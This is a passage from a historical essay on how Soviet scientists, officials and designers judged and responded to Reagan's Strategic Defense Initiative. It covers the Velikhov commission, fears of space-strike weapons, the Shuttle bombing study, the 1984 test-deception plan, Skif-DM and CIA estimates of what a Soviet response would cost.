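Velikhov and Sagdeev also ran a public study of SDI with the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin. They worked closely with American scientists, and drafts of their report circulated in Moscow in 1983. The public study alone would be weak evidence of what Soviet experts believed, because their government wanted the world to think SDI was a bad idea. But the Velikhov commission worked in private for the body that oversaw the defence industry, and Podvig thinks it almost certain that the two groups reached very similar conclusions.

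For the commission's conclusions, Podvig relies on a 2002 interview with N. N. Detinov, who co-wrote a book on Soviet arms-control decisions, and on a Soviet memo of December 1986 about Robert Gates's speech in San Francisco. He does not cite the commission's report, so we know roughly what it concluded but not how it arrived at the date. Internal reports also recommended more research on directed energy, which may have helped the defence industry argue for a programme of its own.

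*It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, by Yonas, describes the alarming papers that Gorbachev's political and military advisers gave him before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Yonas had been SDI's first chief scientist and knew how little the programme had achieved by then. The advisers told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based missile defence. They also reported that the Americans thought a layered defence should let through at most 0.1 per cent of attacking missiles, or one or two out of 1,400. This was what American planners wanted, but a worried reader could easily have taken it for a forecast.

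| Who made the estimate | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Velikhov commission | Prototypes of directed-energy weapons | Unlikely before about 2000 |
| Gorbachev's advisers, 1986 | Full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other new weapons | Second half of the 1990s |
| Soviet negotiators and military experts, as Velikhov remembered them | American weapons deployed in space | By 1990 |

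The commission and the advisers disagreed less than they seem to, since a country that began full-scale development in the late 1990s might well have its first prototypes around 2000. The expectation of deployment by 1990 does not fit with these dates. Yonas had helped to write the American plan, which called for five years of research, costing $25 billion, before a decision on whether to deploy a defence. To have weapons in space by 1990, the United States would have had to finish the research, decide to deploy and build the system almost at once.

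Reagan encouraged Moscow to overestimate SDI. According to Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, the president claimed that a system could be ready to deploy "within a very few years". Some Soviet officials also had an interest in believing this. M. I. Gerasev, of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, recalled "zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" because they expected the government to fund their own projects generously.

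### Two years of little interest

The archives show no sign of panic in the initiative's first two years. The Military-Industrial Commission held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could link none of their subjects to Reagan's initiative. That August, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons. Podvig traces both steps to earlier Soviet efforts and to a campaign by scientists in several countries, although they looked like a reply to Reagan.

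According to Podvig, internal estimates by the Soviet military and defence industry did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. There was little to study at first, as the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* notes that the programme did not formally exist until January 1984. The Soviet defence industry reacted faster to American hardware than to SDI. In November 1984, two weeks after the second test of an American anti-satellite missile carried by a fighter, the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon.

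Podvig's main source is one official's collection of papers, which may not cover other discussions. Andropov had also denounced the plan within days of Reagan's speech, but his accusation followed from the familiar theory of deterrence and required no knowledge of lasers.

The Soviet leadership approved a large research programme in July 1985, so V. V. Shlykov, a department head in Soviet military intelligence, exaggerated when he later claimed that "nobody cared" about SDI and nobody considered a practical response. In March 1986, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He said they could not disregard such a dangerous programme, but "should overcome our obsession with it". Yet seven months later, at Reykjavik, he gave up an agreement on deep nuclear cuts because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory.

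### Reasons to fear a defence that might fail

A partial defence might stop a retaliation that a first strike had already weakened, and in 1983 Soviet planners could see the United States acquiring weapons that might be used for such a strike. It was building missiles better able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and it was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, which could in theory hit Soviet territory at very short notice. Podvig writes that, to Moscow, these steps and missile defence looked like a coordinated effort to change the strategic balance.

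The same logic explains why Soviet negotiators would not reduce their missiles without limits on defences. Suppose again that a defence can shoot down 500 warheads and that 600 come back after a first strike. If both countries had first cut their arsenals in half, only about 300 would come back, and the same defence could stop them all instead of letting 100 through. Disarmament would therefore make a mediocre defence more valuable. Podvig found that the Soviet side believed this about missile defences in general, not in response to anything specific in SDI.

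This was a good reason to want a treaty, but it does not explain the urgency. The Pershing missiles arrived at the end of 1983, while Soviet experts did not expect the first beam-weapon prototypes until about 2000. They also thought that decoys and faster-burning rockets would probably overcome the defence.

Westwick lists several other explanations that Western analysts proposed. One was Soviet faith in American ingenuity, since the United States had produced a series of new weapons, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev was convinced the Americans had already developed successful SDI technology. Shultz was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, but he had sat beside Reagan at Reykjavik. Judging new projects only by past American successes tends to overestimate their chances, because it leaves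 out failures such as the United States' own charged-particle beam weapon, which it had abandoned.

Soviet leaders also felt betrayed. They had pursued missile defence in the 1960s, then accepted the American argument that it undermined deterrence and signed the ABM Treaty. Now an American president was rejecting that argument. This explanation does not depend on SDI working, since the programme could wreck the treaty long before it produced a weapon. In 1985 Washington was also openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this debate contributed to the Soviet decisions of that July by strengthening the impression that arms control as a whole was collapsing.

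American analysts most often explained Moscow's reaction to SDI as a matter of prestige. They thought Soviet leaders felt they had earned equality with the United States in 1945, lost it to the atomic bomb, regained it at great cost, and might now lose it again because of SDI. This may well be true, but it is hard to test, because almost any strong Soviet reaction would fit it.

Some of the alarm was useful to Moscow. *Threat and opportunity*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School on Soviet reactions up to November 1985, argues that Soviet leaders saw SDI as both a danger and a chance to divide Western Europe from the United States. Gorbachev campaigned against the programme in public, telling a group of Nobel laureates in November 1985 that tension would reach an unprecedented level if it went ahead, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing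 Tensions to Soar*. But propaganda does not explain why he complained of an "obsession" to his own advisers. The campaign also weakened Moscow's bargaining position, since the more the Soviet side demanded limits on SDI, the more the United States could ask in return.

Oleg Baklanov, who headed the Soviet space industry and later the whole defence industry, said that Gorbachev knew SDI was a myth and used it as a pretext for surrendering to the Americans. Baklanov had joined the failed 1991 coup against Gorbachev, so he was hardly impartial.

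Podvig adds an explanation that the Western analysts missed. Soviet political leaders could not easily resist their own defence industry, which wanted to match the American programme. As long as SDI continued, the industry could argue for more money, whether or not the American weapons worked. Yonas suggests that at Reykjavik Gorbachev feared his own weapons builders more than SDI. He admits that part of this is guesswork, but the industry's pressure is well documented.

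### Weapons that could fire downwards

Westwick argues that many Soviet officials saw SDI as a weapon for attacking the ground, and not only as the missile defense described in all these explanations. They preferred the term "space-strike weapons", which the Soviet military had chosen to cover orbiting devices that could hit targets on Earth as well as missiles in flight.

If they were right, most of the Soviet countermeasures would not have helped, because a decoy balloon or a faster rocket may save a missile from a laser but does nothing to protect a city, an airfield or a radar. A physicist could therefore believe that SDI would fail as a defence and still fear the weapons it might produce, as Sagdeev and Kokoshin seem to have done. Their group's draft report of 1983 warned that a space-based system could serve as "a direct weapon of attack", suited to a first strike. The version published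 in 1984 had a chapter on the subject, which explained that beams could blind an enemy's command centres and cut its communications.

American designers were also discussing a "third generation" of nuclear weapons, which would channel an explosion in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb about 36,000 kilometres up produces a beam of microwaves that destroys electronics over an area larger than Moscow. Such an attack might disable the government without killing many people, which would make it hard to justify destroying New York in return.

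Soviet officers worried most about losing warning time. General Batenin told a disarmament meeting in 1986 that an attack from space could come "in nanoseconds", which would leave the General Staff no time to decide anything. Light takes more than three milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, but that is still too short for a decision, whereas a missile from the United States took about half an hour to arrive.

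Soviet designers also had their own plans in mind when they judged the Strategic Defense Initiative. The 1976 Soviet decree that started the Skif laser concerned weapons for combat "in space and from space". The Energia design bureau had planned armed space stations, including one meant to strike targets on the ground. Engineers who had worked on such a station would naturally suspect that the Americans had thought of it too.

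Gorbachev (1985) raised the fear with Reagan in *Gorbachev to Reagan*, a letter dated 10 June. In the passages that Westwick quotes, he wrote that the Americans talked about missile defence but were developing "a new strategic offensive weapon". He argued that it made no difference whether a disarming first strike used ballistic missiles or lasers, except that lasers could carry it out almost instantly. He added that the public had barely noticed this side of SDI, but responsible leaders and military experts had.

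Washington barely noticed it either. In his covering note, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, Shultz told Reagan that "at first glance" the letter contained nothing "particularly new". He promised a fuller analysis later.

### Could lasers burn cities?

Some Americans had already considered the possibility. Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist who had helped interest Reagan in missile defence, told him in 1982 that beams from space could devastate equipment over very large areas of enemy territory. Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, analysts at the defence research company R&D Associates, finished the most detailed study on 28 May 1985, less than two weeks before Gorbachev's letter.

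Latter and Martinelli calculated how much heat a fleet of laser satellites could deliver to the ground, allowing for beam spread and turbulence. They looked at what would catch fire in a city, including people's clothing. They concluded that a Soviet laser system good enough for missile defence could burn an American city in minutes and the whole country in minutes to hours. The United States could deter this only by threatening to retaliate, so SDI might replace one form of deterrence with another.

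A rough calculation shows why they took the idea seriously. A 25-megawatt laser that needs 1.5 seconds to put a kilojoule on each square centimetre of a missile could put 40 joules on the same area in 0.06 seconds. If that is enough to set fire to curtains or dry grass, the laser could light about 1,000 fires a minute, ignoring the time it would lose re-aiming and the energy it would lose in the air. Water vapour absorbs most of the light from a hydrogen-fluoride laser, so an attacker would need a different wavelength and clear skies.

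The study drew no public response, but Gorbachev's preoccupation with the subject at the Geneva summit in November 1985 impressed several American officials. Paul Nitze, the veteran arms-control adviser, told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced". The State Department had by then asked the National Academy of Sciences for technical advice. In March 1986, three physicists from the Academy's arms-control committee, Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin, briefed the department.

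Soviet analysts judged in one paper that weapons for attacking the ground from space were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. They considered lasers inefficient at starting fires and useless against missile silos, but more dangerous to soft targets such as aircraft and submarines in port. The most powerful offensive use of lasers might be to blind soldiers or civilians over wide areas. This finding troubled two of the experts who reviewed the paper before a committee circulated it.

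Clouds alone make the laser a poor weapon for destroying a country. If cloud covers each of 20 cities a third of the time, and the weather in each is independent, all 20 will be clear together on about one day in 3,300. Real weather is not fully independent, so such days would be more common, but an attacker would still have to wait. Under the same assumptions, three radar stations would all be clear on about 30 per cent of days. The Soviet fear of a sudden strike to blind the command system was therefore more reasonable than the fear that lasers would burn cities.

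Westwick presents the threat of space-strike weapons as one of several causes of the alarm. Much of his evidence comes from statements by Soviet officials, who also had reasons to make SDI sound aggressive. Colonel General Nikolai Chervov, one of the main believers he names, had misled the press about the purpose of the lasers at Sary Shagan. Podvig, working from the internal papers, mentions space-strike weapons mainly as something Soviet designers were researching themselves. But the fear was older than the propaganda campaign. Before SDI, Soviet representatives had asked whether particle beams counted as weapons of mass destruction, which a 1967 treaty bans from space. The fear also lasted until at least May 1988, when Gorbachev again raised the danger to targets on Earth at the Moscow summit, after he had signed a missile treaty without any limits on SDI.

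### From capability to intent

The Academy's physicists told the State Department that American negotiators could "credibly maintain" that SDI had no offensive purpose. Shultz had suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI, but the physicists saw no reason to distinguish between the two. At Reykjavik, Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI was not meant to strike targets on the ground, and that no weapons were faster, more reliable or more effective than ballistic missiles.

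This argument was reasonable if Soviet leaders compared weapons by how much they could destroy, since the United States could already destroy any Soviet city without an expensive laser that clouds could stop. But leaders who feared a surprise attack above all would care more about the half-hour of warning that a missile attack gave them.

Gorbachev rejected the American approach in a letter of June 1985, writing that no country would rely on assurances of good intentions and that "any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities". Reagan replied in November that he understood such matters could not be "taken on faith", and then repeated that the United States did not intend to use SDI to gain an advantage.

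Judging a rival by its capabilities is sensible when the weapon exists, because a new government inherits the weapons without being bound by the old one's promises. In 1985, however, the United States had no laser that could shoot down a missile, let alone burn a city, so Soviet officials were judging it by a capability they imagined. They assumed that the laser would work, although the Velikhov commission thought a prototype was unlikely within fifteen years, and then treated its possible uses as evidence of what the Americans wanted now. Each assumption might be prudent on its own, but together they led Soviet officials to see an uncertain research project as a plan for a first strike.

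The misunderstanding was partly a failure of imagination in Washington. Westwick points out that Reagan's whole purpose was to move away from offensive weapons, so admitting that SDI might produce new ones would have undermined the case for it. If American officials meant what they said, the United States would have given up little by accepting a ban on attacking the ground from space. The ban would not have settled the dispute about missile defence, and it would have been hard to verify because the same laser could both shoot down missiles and attack the ground.

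### The Space Shuttle as a bomber

Soviet analysts had already misread an American space project in the 1970s. In an earlier version of his study, Podvig (2013) wrote that SDI's reliance on space convinced Soviet leaders that their worries about the US space programme were justified. He left that sentence out of the later version, but there is good evidence that Soviet leaders had these worries, and much of it concerns the Space Shuttle.

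NASA promised that a reusable spacecraft would make reaching orbit much cheaper, but analysts at TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet institute for space research and development, checked the figures and found no savings. The institute's director, Yuri Mozzhorin, recalled in an interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* that the United States had been launching less than 150 tonnes a year and now planned to launch 1,770. It also planned to bring back 820 tonnes from orbit, having previously returned nothing. Mozzhorin concluded that the programme "clearly had a focused military goal".

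The Shuttle would carry 1,770 tonnes a year if it flew 60 times with a full load of 29.5 tonnes. Mozzhorin's analysts were right to find this figure strange. They decided that the Shuttle would carry experimental lasers and particle beams that could destroy missiles from thousands of kilometres away. They thought the Americans would need to test these weapons in space and bring them home for adjustment, which would explain why the Shuttle could land with more than 14 tonnes on board.

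Two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, reached a different conclusion in 1976. Okhotsimsky had worked out the flight paths of Sputnik and the first Soviet intercontinental missile. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, the two men could find only one real advantage of the Shuttle over ordinary rockets. On its way down, it could glide about 2,000 kilometres to either side of its path, at least four times as far as a capsule. This would let it take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once and land where it had started. The US Air Force had asked for this ability, so the two men inferred that single-orbit military flights were the main purpose of the programme.

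They then worked out how such a flight might attack Moscow. The Shuttle would approach from the south, while most Soviet warning radars faced north. It would dive into the atmosphere and release a nuclear bomb at an altitude of 67 kilometres, and the bomb would hit Moscow three or four minutes later. The Shuttle would then fire its engines, climb back out of the atmosphere and glide to California.

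The Shuttle could not have done this, because its cargo doors were on its back and could not open during re-entry. The study never mentioned this problem. One of the NASA flight plans it cited as evidence was designed to avoid crossing the Soviet Union. An American report had described the Defense Department as an important future user of the Shuttle, but the study mistranslated this as the main future user.

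Other habits of thought misled the authors. Sikharulidze was an expert on re-entry, and his manoeuvre resembled one that Soviet engineers had devised for spacecraft returning from the Moon. The Soviet Union had tested a system for bombing the United States from orbit, and had no civilian space agency. Whenever a fact had two possible explanations, the authors chose the more threatening one.

The economic argument is more instructive because the Soviet arithmetic was correct. The Shuttle flew just over 130 missions in about thirty years, or between four and five a year instead of 60, and it never became cheap. The analysts' mistake was to assume that the Americans could do the same sums and must therefore be hiding their real reason for building it. As The Space Review puts it, "the Americans were lying to themselves." NASA had promised savings to get the programme approved, and many people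 believed the promise.

Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who was in charge of building the airframe of the Soviet shuttle, Buran, rejected the bombing theory and called the study "nonsense". The government approved Buran on 17 February 1976, nine days before the institute printed the first version of the study, so the study could not have persuaded the leadership to build the shuttle, although Soviet engineers later credited it with doing so. The government made the decision because it was suspicious of the American Shuttle, and the mathematicians only reinforced that suspicion.

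American officials foresaw part of the problem. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, opposed a proposal to launch all Shuttles from Florida. Northbound flights from Florida would pass over the Soviet Union and look much like a missile attack on radar. Perry defended the planned launch site at Vandenberg partly on these grounds. He was apparently unaware that Vandenberg itself had alarmed the mathematicians.

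The same reasoning could easily carry over to SDI. If Soviet physicists calculated that the shield could not protect American cities, and the Americans were competent enough to know this too, then the weapons must be for something else. None of the documents that Podvig or Westwick cites sets out the argument in this form. But Westwick reports that TsNIIMash, still under Mozzhorin, was a main source of the "hotheads" who believed that SDI was offensive. A simpler explanation, again, was that Reagan wanted a shield, and many of the people around him either shared his hopes or did not contradict him.

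### The Homing Overlay deception

In 1993 a New York Times story suggested that the United States had caused the Soviet alarm on purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former Reagan administration officials said that SDI's managers had rigged a missile-defence test in 1984 and faked other data to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies". They said the deception helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response.

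The test was part of the Homing Overlay Experiment, which the Army had begun planning in 1976, long before SDI. A rocket launched from Kwajalein, in the Pacific, carried an interceptor that was supposed to find a dummy warhead by its heat and collide with it, without using any beams. The Army tried this four times in 1983 and 1984 and reported a hit on the fourth attempt.

Congress asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviet Union by making a near miss look like a hit. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. The records indicated that the interceptor did hit the target in the fourth test. It steered with its own infrared sensor, without a homing beacon, and the collision destroyed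 the target without an explosive charge.

GAO found that engineers had made the target easier to see in infrared light. It considered this reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. Still, hitting a brightened target was weaker evidence of how the interceptor would perform against a real Soviet warhead, and anyone in Moscow or Washington who did not know about the change could have overrated the result.

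The deception plan therefore cannot explain much of the Soviet reaction. The planners never produced the false hit. Even a convincing one would have shown only that a ground-launched rocket could hit a single warhead, whereas Gorbachev's letter was about lasers in space. Soviet leaders had also denounced SDI before the successful test.

Other disinformation may have had more effect. Defense Secretary Les Aspin defended the accuracy of the 1984 test report but acknowledged that US officials had tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about SDI's effectiveness, according to FAS's *Defense Department Report, Thursday, September 9* (1993). Yonas, who had run SDI's science, suspects that the frightening advice Gorbachev received may have come from a CIA operation that fed false technical information to Soviet spies, but he does not identify any false report about SDI that reached Gorbachev. When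 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history", Yonas answered that "there was no sting, there was no plan".

GAO found that the Defense Department had not told Congress about the deception plan or the brightened target while Congress was deciding how much to spend on SDI. By the time Aspin spoke in 1993, a newer law required the department to warn Congress before spreading false information about such tests and to give it the true results.

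## What each side built in response

Neither alarm led to a weapon that could stop a missile attack, but both helped engineers and officials get funding for new projects. In the United States, this funding began several years before SDI and went to lasers, although Keegan had warned of a particle beam.

### American lasers after 1977

Pike argues that the uproar over Keegan's claims gave the Carter administration the political impetus for a much larger directed-energy programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology, oversaw the effort to put a laser in space. Engineers began work on Alpha, a chemical laser, in 1978. Contracts for Talon Gold, a system for aiming the beam, followed in 1979, and the Large Optics Demonstration Experiment started in 1980. Pike says these projects later formed the basis of SDI.

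The dates are consistent with the furore having influenced the budgets, but Pike offers no document that connects the two. Carter and his defence secretary had publicly rejected Keegan's claim. They may have funded lasers as a precaution, or to satisfy Congress, without believing him.

Aaron Bateman's history *Weapons in Space* (2024), which draws on recently declassified American, Soviet and British records (Pennington 2025), points to an earlier cause. According to The Space Review, American policy had shifted by the mid-1970s, when fears of Soviet anti-satellite weapons led President Gerald Ford to conclude that space was no longer a "sanctuary". Ford left office in January 1977, more than three months before Aviation Week published Keegan's case.

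Other people were campaigning for space weapons before SDI. The Arms Control Association's *Weapons in Space*, another review of Bateman's book, mentions a "laser lobby" of 39 senators that Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming assembled to support missile defence in space. Keegan's claims probably made funding easier to get, but the United States might well have worked on space lasers without them.

Beams became less central to SDI as the programme went on. By June 1987 its managers had endorsed a three-phase plan, which the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) summarises. The first phase, planned for 1992 to 1995, would probably rely on interceptors that destroy missiles by colliding with them. The second would add more interceptors and better sensors, and only the third, starting in 1999, would put directed-energy weapons in space. None of this happened on schedule. Thirty years after Reagan's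 speech, Podvig (2013) wrote that SDI had never produced anything resembling a workable defence. The remaining hope was that a few dozen interceptors could stop a handful of missiles from North Korea or Iran.

### D-20 and SK-1000

Soviet leaders came closest to copying SDI with the research programme they approved on 15 July 1985. Podvig describes two large packages, one for each main ministry involved. The Ministry of the Radio Industry ran D-20, which covered ground-based missile defences. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran SK-1000, which covered space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons.

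Most of the projects were older than SDI. D-20 centred on A-135, a new defence for Moscow that the government first approved in 1978. S-550, a mobile system to protect especially important sites, continued an effort that began in the early 1960s. SK-1000 included two projects that had started at the same time, the Skif laser and the Kaskad orbiting interceptors.

Two of the anti-satellite projects were new: Kamin, which would put mines in orbit, and Naryad-V, which would launch interceptors on SS-19 missiles. Naryad-V worked much like IS, an anti-satellite system the Soviet Union had deployed in the early 1970s, but Naryad-V could reach higher orbits. It also belonged entirely to the Ministry of General Machine Building, whereas a design bureau of the Ministry of Radio Industry had led the work on IS.

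SK-1000 also covered nearly every rocket and satellite the Soviet Union was developing, including the Mir space station and navigation satellites. Podvig thinks the industry bundled these projects with the response to SDI to get more reliable access to resources.

American intelligence noticed some of the reshuffling. The CIA had a report that funding for "space defense" research rose fivefold in 1984 while total funding for science and technology stayed the same. This could mean that laboratories had changed direction, or that they had relabeled work already under way.

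Copying SDI in full would have been very hard for the Soviet Union. The CIA noted that the software to run such a defence might need several million lines of code, while the largest Soviet military systems had a few hundred thousand. By 1987 Soviet planners had also lost confidence in their own missile defence programme. The military had drawn up specifications that no engineer could realistically meet, and new estimates assigned the A-135 missile defence system and its successors a much smaller role than the optimistic estimates of 1985 had. A-135 finally entered "experimental service" in December 1989.

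### A spacecraft without its laser

Political pressure led the Skif project to produce hardware before the technology was ready. The project still lacked a suitable laser in the summer of 1984, when the ministry ordered a demonstration craft, Skif-D. It would carry the laser from the Dreif aircraft, although that laser could not be used against satellites.

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership told the industry to launch a spacecraft as early as 1986, even if it was only a mock-up with little working equipment. The craft, named Skif-DM and also known as Polyus, would go up on the first flight of Energiya, a new heavy rocket. Podvig attributes the hurry to the industry's need to show that it could build complex systems in space, which would help justify the rest of the programme.

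By the autumn of 1986 Skif-DM was largely complete and had become more than a mock-up. It had a radar and a low-power laser for tracking, and could release targets for them to follow. The engineers also planned to test an exhaust system, because the Dreif laser worked by expanding hot gas. In orbit, the escaping gas would push the spacecraft off its aim unless the jets cancelled each other out.

### "It's laboratory or goodbye"

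While engineers were finishing this craft, Gorbachev went to Reykjavik in October 1986 to demand that the United States keep SDI out of space. Near the end of the summit, Reagan said he would be content to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed. But Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to laboratories for ten years, while Reagan insisted on the right to do any testing and development that the ABM Treaty permitted. Yonas quotes Gorbachev's final position as "It's laboratory or goodbye." According to Adelman, the US arms-control chief, Gorbachev repeated the demand twenty times on the last afternoon.

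Yonas thinks Reagan could have accepted limiting SDI to the laboratory, because the programme had enough unsolved problems to occupy its laboratories for years and the word "laboratory" could be interpreted broadly. Shultz had advised Reagan before the summit to offer the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" on SDI, meaning a concession that gave up nothing. Reagan's hard-line advisers replied that Congress would stop paying for a restricted programme. Yonas disagrees, because in his experience Congress had increased funding for weapons laboratories after agreements limited nuclear tests.

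The two leaders might not have achieved nuclear disarmament even without the dispute over one word. Yonas admits that neither had the support of his own advisers and that both would have met enormous resistance at home. In a note published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, a senior American intelligence official thought it highly unlikely that Moscow would give up ballistic missiles while both sides kept bombers and cruise missiles.

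Yonas also suggests that Gorbachev was really worried about the approaching Energiya launch and hoped that a deal would give him a reason to stop it. A ban on testing in space would have covered Skif-DM. But the launch was still seven months away, and Gorbachev was already in charge when the leadership accelerated the project in 1985.

### The launch of May 1987

After Reykjavik, Skif-DM became an embarrassment. In February 1987 the state commission in charge of the flight cancelled the release and tracking of targets, along with the exhaust test, because they looked too much like weapons tests.

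Gorbachev visited the Baikonur launch site that May. According to Yonas, Gorbachev announced on arrival that there would be no launch, then gave permission the next day after a briefing by Oleg Baklanov, the head of the space industry. Podvig says only that the mission was nearly cancelled and that the Politburo approved it at the last moment. In both accounts, Gorbachev told the staff that he opposed weapons in space.

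The Energiya rocket took off on 15 May 1987 and performed well, but its payload, the Skif-DM spacecraft, failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system. Yonas also blames software, but writes as if the fault lay in the Energiya launch itself. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union lost the spacecraft but had a working heavy rocket.

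Sources disagree more about what Polyus carried. James Benford, the physicist who questioned the Sary Shagan visit, called Polyus a 1-megawatt laser. Yonas describes it as a mock-up that would have tested components for a carbon dioxide laser meant to reach a megawatt eventually. Podvig writes that the engineers planned to install the large laser on later flights. Benford probably confused the planned weapon with the craft that flew.

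Podvig thinks the failure spared Moscow a diplomatic setback, since a successful flight would have undercut its campaign against weapons in space. Work on the next craft had stopped by September 1987, although nobody formally cancelled it. Soviet officials usually let unwanted projects run out of money, which made it hard for foreign analysts to know that one had ended.

### Cheaper ways to defeat a shield

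On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the military what forces the country would need if the two sides agreed on cuts. It also asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defence, especially its space-based parts. This led to two programmes, which the Defence Council considered in July 1987 and the leadership approved soon afterwards.

The Soviet programme Protivodeystviye, or "counteraction", was meant to help missiles get through an American defence. Besides faster engines, spinning missiles and decoys, its designers studied a "modular" version of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. It would carry eight small second stages instead of one, so the defence would face eight targets as soon as the first stage separated. The designers expected no significant loss of payload.

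Some of the ideas were similar to American ones. The planners considered placing silos only 0.5 to 1 kilometre apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10, much like the "Densepack" layout that the United States had considered for the MX. The first warheads to explode were supposed to destroy the ones arriving behind them.

The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the satellites. It combined an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter, an upgrade of the old IS system, and a non-nuclear interceptor that would let Moscow's missile defence hit satellites in low orbit. Like the packages of 1985, it also included projects with other purposes, such as early-warning satellites.

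Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. The second figure overstates the saving, because SK-1000 included most of the space programme, much of which the country would have paid for anyway. In 2013, Podvig wrote that countermeasures in general would cost at most 5 per cent as much as a Soviet version of SDI. His later study supports that limit only for Kontseptsiya-R. It gives no cost for Protivodeystviye, and new missiles could have been much more expensive.

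Regardless of these figures, both programmes were still cheaper than copying SDI, because most of the projects used proven technology. The Soviet Union was also already replacing its missiles, so it could wait and build any new features into the next generation, due in the mid-1990s.

The Soviet countermeasures were meant for use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. A Soviet memo of January 1987 examined several such scenarios, including one in which both sides halved their forces and the United States then abandoned all the treaties. Podvig argues that having a response even to this scenario gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate.

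### What American analysts expected

American analysts had been trying to predict the Soviet response since 1983. Allen Thomson, a technical analyst at the CIA, helped to draft the National Intelligence Council's *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), which warned that new weapons would put "substantial additional pressures on the Soviet economy". In an internet post, *Re: NMD test fails!* (2000), Thomson recalled writing such lines as placeholders. He asked the economic analysts for something better, but none would provide it, so the placeholders became the agreed judgement of the intelligence agencies.

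A National Intelligence Estimate of February 1983 had said that economic difficulties would not significantly affect Soviet strategic forces. The sentence is therefore probably not an early forecast that SDI would bankrupt the Soviet Union, although it sounds like one. According to Thomson, in roughly these words, anyone who had suggested even a tiny chance of Soviet collapse "would have been branded a kook". The 1983 assessment itself discussed what the Soviets would do from 2005 onward.

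Other forecasts were so broad that almost any Soviet response would have fit them. *Possible Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, an interim research report, found general agreement that Moscow would try to stop, circumvent, emulate and neutralise SDI.

The CIA's 1987 study was more useful because it put prices on the options, though its analysts did not claim that any of them would work.

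| Possible response | What the CIA priced | Cost in billions of 1982 roubles |
|---|---|---|
| More long-range missiles | Ten years' output from existing factories | 73 |
| Bombers and cruise missiles | 320 bombers, tankers and 7,700 missiles | 33 |
| Simple anti-satellite weapons | 200 converted SS-20 missiles, with radars | 3 |
| Larger anti-satellite force | 700 to 1,200 new interceptors, with radars | 16 to 25 |
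| Space mines | 60 | 6 |
| Nationwide missile defence | 3,200 ground-based interceptors, with radars | 50 |

The first two figures include weapons that the CIA expected the Soviet Union to buy anyway. In the cheapest case, an attack on satellites would cost about 6 per cent as much as a nationwide defence, although the CIA left out the cost of the command network that a large attack would need.

The CIA expected Moscow to combine several options. A limited mix would cost less than 35 billion roubles and have only a modest effect on the economy, but a comprehensive one would cost well over 100 billion. The agency therefore thought Soviet leaders were understating the difficulty when they promised a quick and cheap response.

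For its budget projections, the analysts assumed that the economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and that the military would keep its 15 per cent share. This growth would free 185 billion roubles over the decade if other military spending stayed flat, but only about 40 billion if it rose by 2 per cent a year. Working backwards from these figures gives a military budget of about 125 billion roubles a year at the start and about 1,400 billion over the decade. The limited response would have taken about 2.5 per cent of the ten-year total, and a 100-billion-rouble response about 7 per cent.

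That is a burden, but hardly a ruinous one by itself. The CIA worried more about electronics, software and modern machine tools, which the weapons industry would have had to divert from Gorbachev's plans to modernise civilian factories.

The agency correctly reported that Soviet studies favoured countering SDI over copying it, and that Moscow was putting off major purchases until at least the early 1990s. Its doubts about a cheap response were never tested, because the United States did not deploy the planned defence.

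### Separating the missile talks from SDI

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had made every agreement on nuclear weapons depend on limits to SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, publicly opposed this condition at a forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987, two months after Gorbachev released him from internal exile. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and argued that the Soviet Union should pursue missile cuts without waiting for limits on SDI. On 28 February, Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

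The timing suggests that Sakharov may have helped bring about the offer, but Velikhov's experts had been giving the leadership similar technical advice since 1983. The new countermeasure programmes cannot fully explain the offer, because they reached the Defence Council five months after it was made. Earlier studies may explain it, since the January memo already described many of the same measures.

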